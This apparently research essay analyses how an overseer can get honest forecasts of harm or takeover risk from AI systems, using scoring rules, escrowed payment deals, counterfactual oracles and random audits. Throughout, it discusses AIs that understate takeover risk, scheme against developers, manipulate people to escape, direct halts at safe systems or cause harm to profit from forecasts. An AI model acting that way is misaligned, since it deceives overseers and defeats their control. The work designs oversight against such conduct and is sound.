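Weighting also increases how much a forecaster loses by hiding a risk. Suppose no payment may exceed 1 and the forecaster believes the risk's probability is 0.02. Reporting just below the 0.01 threshold lowers its expected payment by 0.0001 under the quadratic rule and by about 0.0009 under the weighted version. A rule that concentrates its whole reward at 0.01 raises this loss to about 0.01 while still making honesty the best policy.

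Misunderstandings do more damage with the weighted question. If the forecaster ignores the weights and reports a 2% risk as 0.02, an overseer who is waiting for 0.5 will let the system run until the risk reaches 50%. The forecaster could easily make this mistake, since announced penalties barely changed models' stated confidence in tests by Wang and colleagues. If the forecaster applies the weights but the overseer forgets them, the overseer will halt the system whenever the risk is above about 1 in 10,000.

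The best evidence on the choice comes from image classifiers. In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, counting errors on pneumonia 99 times as heavily as other errors. They trained a second set of networks counting all errors equally, then applied the tilt formula to the finished predictions. They judged both sets by the weighted score, which ought to favour the networks trained on it. The second set did better in all five runs, with an average loss 7% lower. In two tests on everyday images, its loss was 27% and 15% lower.

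They attribute this to the heavy weight pushing most predictions of pneumonia close to 1, where learning to tell one case from another hardly changes the score. The weights shape the network's answers but weaken its incentive to learn. Autor and colleagues add that the weights strengthen this incentive at very extreme probabilities. By their formula, however, this happens only below about 0.0001 if the total weight is held fixed. At the halting threshold of 0.01, the weights cut the incentive by about 70%. Consistent with this, weighting did worse on pneumonia even though only 0.3% of the training images showed it.

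The advantage was smaller for the final diagnoses than for the probabilities. It was about 6% for pneumonia and disappeared for two of the other three chest conditions. These networks also had no beliefs to misreport, so the result concerns how to train a forecaster, not how to reward one that already has an opinion. It favours training forecasters to give the plain probability and leaving the overseer to weigh the stakes.

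### Stakes the overseer did not choose

A hidden stake distorts the reported odds by the same factor however large the deliberate weight is, because the two multiply. If pay is already worth three times as much to the forecaster in the harmful world, a weight of 99 raises the reported odds of that world 297-fold. When the overseer divides by 99, the odds are still three times too high, as they would be if he had asked for the plain probability.

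Suppose he knows only that the hidden factor lies between one third and three. He may then recover a true probability of 0.01 as anything from about 0.003 to 0.03. If he keeps his threshold at 0.01, he may let a system run when the true risk is 0.029, for an average loss of 2.9 when halting would have lost him 1. He may also halt a system with a risk of 0.0034, losing 1 to avoid an average loss of 0.34. Because letting a risky system run is the worse mistake, he should halt at a lower recovered probability. With a threshold of about 0.006, either mistake adds at most about 0.8 to his average loss.

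If a forecast may be off by a hidden factor of up to ten in either direction, the best threshold leaves the overseer with a worst-case average loss of about 0.98. Halting every system without asking for a forecast is almost as good, since the loss is never more than 1. So the overseer doesn't need to know a forecaster's stakes exactly, but if he is worried about the worst case, he gets little from such a forecast.

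When a forecaster has a hidden stake, ranking its reports is more reliable than comparing them with a threshold. Suppose a company runs 100 systems, ten with a risk of 0.05 and 90 with a risk of 0.002. If the forecaster understates all the odds tenfold, it reports about 0.005 and 0.0002, and an overseer who halts only systems with reported risks above 0.01 halts none. If he instead decides in advance to halt the ten systems with the highest reported risks, he halts the right ten. This requires the stake to be the same for every system.

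Fudenberg and Liang (2026), in *Friend or Foe*, recommend a limit of this kind for an AI whose goals are unknown. In their model, the AI chooses which patients to treat, and the designer fixes the share of each group it may treat instead of trying to work out what it wants. The quota limits the damage if the AI is hostile. Letting all the systems run costs the company 68 on average. Halting the right ten lowers this to 28, while a hostile forecaster that uses the ten halts on safe systems raises it to 76.

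Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer restrict what the AI sees. When treatment is unlikely to help, their best design lets the AI see evidence that could show a patient needs it, but may limit evidence that could show a patient doesn't. If the same design were applied to halting, the forecaster would see all the warning signs but might not see proof that a system is safe, because a hostile forecaster could use that proof to direct halts at safe systems.

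### Payment that depends on human control

Promised pay may be worth much less to an AI after an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Suppose it would be worth a tenth as much, and the forecaster assigns a takeover a probability of 0.2. Its odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 40, so under an ordinary proper scoring rule it reports about 0.024. With the losses in the halting example, the overseer would let a system run even if the forecaster believed the risk of takeover was 0.09.

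Published proposals for paying AIs could easily create such a stake. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* concerns AIs that secretly work against their developers but are too weak to take over on their own. The developer would offer such an AI a donation to a foundation that represents its interests. In return, the AI would reveal its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research or help in other ways. Most of the money would stay in escrow until society had safely come through the arrival of advanced AI and had better tools for judging whether the AI had kept its word.

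Redwood Research sees an advantage in this delay because it gives the AI a stake in a future where humans remain in control. That stake is a good reason for the AI to help prevent a takeover, but it distorts the AI's forecasts of takeover risk. If the escrow pays out only when humans keep control, an AI paid for its forecasts from that escrow can expect to earn the most by reporting no risk of takeover.

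An AI's doubt about being paid does not bias its forecast if the doubt is the same in every world. An AI that sees a 51% chance of being paid whatever happens has a weaker incentive to be accurate, but no reason to favour one outcome. The overseer should therefore care less about whether the AI trusts him to pay than about whether it would trust him as much after a disaster as it would otherwise.

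The overseer could correct the tilt by paying a tenth as much if humans keep control, as long as the money is worth something to the AI after a takeover. If it is worth nothing, no weighting of the payments will help. He can't promise ten times as much after a takeover instead, because he would be in no position to pay. It is more practical to ask about events that people can check while they are still in charge, such as whether testers will get the system to disable its monitoring within a month. The overseer then has to judge for himself how much such a failure would raise the risk of takeover.

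An AI's forecast can also depend on what it would do with the money. Redwood Research suggests that a misaligned AI might care about its own well-being, a near-term cause such as animal welfare, or some odd goal that more resources would advance only up to a point. If the AI expected the winners of a takeover to share its goal, it might welcome the takeover. For a risk-neutral AI, the takeover would then be a fixed gain that doesn't affect its forecast, as long as a dollar would advance its goal equally with or without a takeover. But if the winners would already have satisfied its goal, a dollar would be worth very little to the AI after a takeover, so it would understate the risk.

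Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* points out that we don't know whether models can want anything. A developer who uses the score as a training signal doesn't need to answer that question, because training changes a model's behaviour directly. But no training example will come from a world in which humans have already lost control, so training can't reward accurate forecasts of that outcome either.

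### Forecasts from risk-averse AIs

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) instead recommends training AIs to be risk-averse about resources such as money, whatever their goals turn out to be. Its main example is an AI whose utility for wealth of w dollars is 1 − e^(−0.01w). This AI would prefer a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of controlling the universe. If it discounts future money at 10% a year, $394 is worth as much to it as a wage of about 10 cents a day, so the company could buy its cooperation cheaply.

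Forethought makes this case for cooperation, not for forecasting, where the same utility function lets fixed stakes distort the AI's reports again. An extra $110 makes the next dollar worth a third as much to this AI, so if its wealth differs by $110 between the harmful world and the safe one, its forecast is off by a factor of three. The error would be larger if the harm led the company to close the project and the AI lost its whole $394 wage package, while a foundation still paid it for the forecast. Forecasting pay would then be worth 51 times as much to the AI in the harmful world, and it would report a true risk of 0.01 as 0.34.

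Forethought advises paying tens or hundreds of times the minimum as a safety margin, which would make the tilt far larger. A risk-neutral AI with the same wages would report honestly. Unless the company can guarantee the same wages whether or not the harm happens, it may therefore have to choose between an AI it can cheaply persuade not to rebel and one whose forecasts it can accept as stated.

Even if an AI has this utility function, a trainer still needs to know about any wage that stops when the forecast harm occurs. Forethought notes that such an AI makes the same choices whatever other risks it faces, so a trainer doesn't need to know how much money it has or expects. But this holds only for risks that are independent of the choice, and that wage is not independent of a bet on the harm.

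Forethought also considers how the chance of receiving and spending pay after a catastrophe would affect obedience. If that chance is above 50%, the AI would follow instructions even when they doubled the risk of catastrophe. If it is above 90%, the AI would follow them even when they raised the risk tenfold. A 50% chance may be enough for obedience, but it would distort forecasts. If the AI is almost sure to be paid when there is no catastrophe, it would report half its true odds of one. For example, it would report a belief of 0.2 as 0.11, even if its wealth were the same in both cases.

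The timing of payment can also bias a forecast. A harm may be discovered immediately, while the overseer may need five years to conclude that none occurred. An AI that discounts money at 10% a year values the earlier payment 1.6 times as much as the later one, so it reports a 0.016 probability of harm when it believes the probability is 0.01. Paying on the same date in both cases removes this error.

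### When a halt hides the outcome

If the overseer halts the system, he never learns whether it would have caused harm, so he can't score the forecast. Suppose he pays by the quadratic rule, with a maximum of 1, when the system runs, and pays nothing when he halts it. The forecaster then does best by never causing a halt. Even if it is certain of harm, it earns about 0.02 by reporting a probability just under the halting threshold of 0.01, and nothing by reporting truthfully.

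The overseer can correct this by giving the forecaster a fixed score whenever he halts. He sets this score at 0.9901, which is what an honest forecaster expects when it believes the risk is 0.01. A forecaster that believes the risk is 0.02 gets 0.9901 by causing a halt and expects 0.9803 if it hides the risk. So a forecaster causes a halt exactly when it believes the risk is above 0.01. The overseer no longer learns how far above the threshold the risk is, but he doesn't need to know that to decide.

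But even a small stake in the decision can outweigh the incentive to report honestly. Suppose a halt would also cost the forecaster a week's wages at 10 cents a day. The maximum score would have to be worth more than $70 to make the forecaster reveal a risk of 0.02. Continuing to pay the wages during a halt would be much cheaper. Boutilier's deduction can offset a known stake like this, and Hudson's competing forecasters would have no reason to prefer whichever option is easier to predict.

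Armstrong and O'Rourke proposed another approach, the *counterfactual oracle*. An oracle is an AI that can act only by answering questions, and they worried that it might use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it. A forecaster could manipulate people without being trained to do so. Hudson points out that a model trained only on past events, which its forecasts couldn't affect, might start to influence outcomes once it knows that it can.

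Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, have the oracle write its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it. Usually, the oracle shuts down with no reward, and people then read the answer. Occasionally, the answer is randomly selected to stay unread forever, and an automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle by a proper scoring rule. The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer has no influence, so it does best to forecast what will happen if nobody reads the answer.

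This amounts to deliberately weighting worlds by one or zero, although Armstrong and O'Rourke don't describe it that way. There are four worlds, since the answer may or may not be read and the harm may or may not happen. The score counts fully in the two worlds where nobody reads the answer and not at all in the other two. The tilted probability of harm is then the probability of harm given that nobody reads the answer, just as paying only if a project gets its permit gives the probability of success given a permit. Unlike the weight of 99, these weights don't inflate the risk, because they are the same whether or not the harm happens.

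An overseer needs exactly this probability, provided he lets the system run when he doesn't see a forecast. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that people who ask an oracle about future risks want to act on its predictions so that they don't come true. However, the overseer must sometimes go without the forecast. If that happens once in 100 times and the risk is 0.02, his average loss on that occasion is 2 instead of 1, which adds 0.01 per forecast. The method is unusable for a harm that he could not accept even once. The paper offers a variant in which the unread answers occur only in the model of the world that the AI uses for planning. Nobody then has to discard a real warning, but the designers must be able to control which model the AI plans with.

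A small experiment by Armstrong and O'Rourke shows the difference between forecasting what would happen if nobody read the forecast and forecasting what will happen when people do. They trained a neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read the prediction, a company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would otherwise have earned 6, the counterfactual forecast is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. For its published forecast to be correct, an oracle would have to predict 10.5, which would then come true. As intended, the network's error fell to zero when nobody read its predictions but not when people did.

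The overseer must not respond to a missing forecast by asking another copy of the oracle. If he would ask a second copy, believe it and halt the system, the first copy would expect this and forecast no harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore forbid repeating the question.

Their design also assumes that the oracle cares only about its reward. If it also wants the system to keep running, scoring only one answer in 100 makes the average penalty for lying 100 times smaller. The overseer could multiply the reward by 100 to compensate, but he would still need some idea of how strongly the oracle wants the system to keep running.

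### Harms that nobody detects

A forecaster rewarded based on the harms an overseer observes will forecast the harms he will observe. If he detects half of all harms, it reports a true risk of 0.02 as 0.01. If he detects a tenth, it reports 0.002, and he lets the system run. He could correct for a known detection rate, but he is least likely to know the rate for subtle harms, such as sabotaged research.

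The best remedy is to choose some cases at random, investigate them thoroughly and pay only for forecasts about those. As with the unread answers, the score then counts fully in worlds where the case is audited and not at all in the others. Random selection makes the audited cases representative, and the overseer can raise the pay to make up for auditing only a few. He can also plant harms and count how many the auditors find. Forethought proposes audits for judging other AI work that is hard to check, such as safety research, and audits seem to suit forecasts at least as well.

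Harms that even a thorough audit would miss remain a problem. Redwood Research's plan to judge the AI's conduct years later, with better tools, would catch some of them. But a payment that arrives years later is more likely to depend on humans staying in control. The overseer therefore has to choose between a forecast that leaves out hidden harms and one that leaves out the worlds in which nobody pays. Waiting seems worthwhile for sabotage that would come to light within a year or two, but not for anything that could itself lead to a takeover.

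### Paying for harm

With the weight of 99, a forecaster that reports 0.67 receives about 88 if the harm happens and 0.55 if it doesn't, so it has a strong reason to cause the harm if it can. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) raises this problem for prediction markets, where a contract on a terrorist attack may encourage terrorism and a contract on a product launch may encourage sabotage. The paper identifies all the proper scoring rules that avoid the problem.

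In the halting example, a risk-neutral forecaster has no financial reason to cause harm if the overseer pays it a fixed bonus of 99 whenever no harm occurs. The bonus doesn't change which report is best for the forecaster, but whatever it has reported, it now earns at least as much if the system stays safe as if harm occurs. If 1 unit is a cent, the bonus costs about a dollar per forecast. The total cost grows with the number of forecasters. Shi and colleagues prove that with n forecasters, a scheme that never rewards harmful action can cost on the order of n times as much as one that may reward it.

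The plain quadratic rule needs a safety bonus of only 1, compared with 99 under the weighted rule. A forecaster that reports 0.02 already scores almost 1 if no harm occurs and only 0.04 if it does. It could still gain by confidently predicting harm and then causing it, but the bonus removes that motive. The smaller bonus is a stronger reason to ask for the plain probability than any simplification of the arithmetic.

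With a risk-averse AI, a bonus for safety could replace the weights. If Forethought's example AI were going to receive $460 in the safe world, it would value a few cents of forecasting pay 99 times as much in the harmful world as in the safe one. It would then report a belief of 0.01 as 0.5 while strongly preferring that no harm occur. But the overseer would have to know the AI's risk aversion very precisely, and nobody can yet train an AI's attitude to risk that exactly. If the risk-aversion figure in its utility function were 0.008 instead of 0.01, the weight would be about 40, and at 0.012 it would be about 250.

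Experience with human traders is fairly reassuring. Overcoming Bias' *Market Sabotage is Rare* concludes that successful sabotage for trading profit is uncommon and seems limited to people who can do the damage themselves and feel safe from detection. A forecaster with no access to the system is much less able to sabotage it than those people are. An AI forecasting its own conduct is more able to, since it can cause harm simply by misbehaving and may know which misbehaviour the overseer would miss. For those forecasts, the overseer should pay nothing extra for harm and use the plain rule with a bonus for safety.
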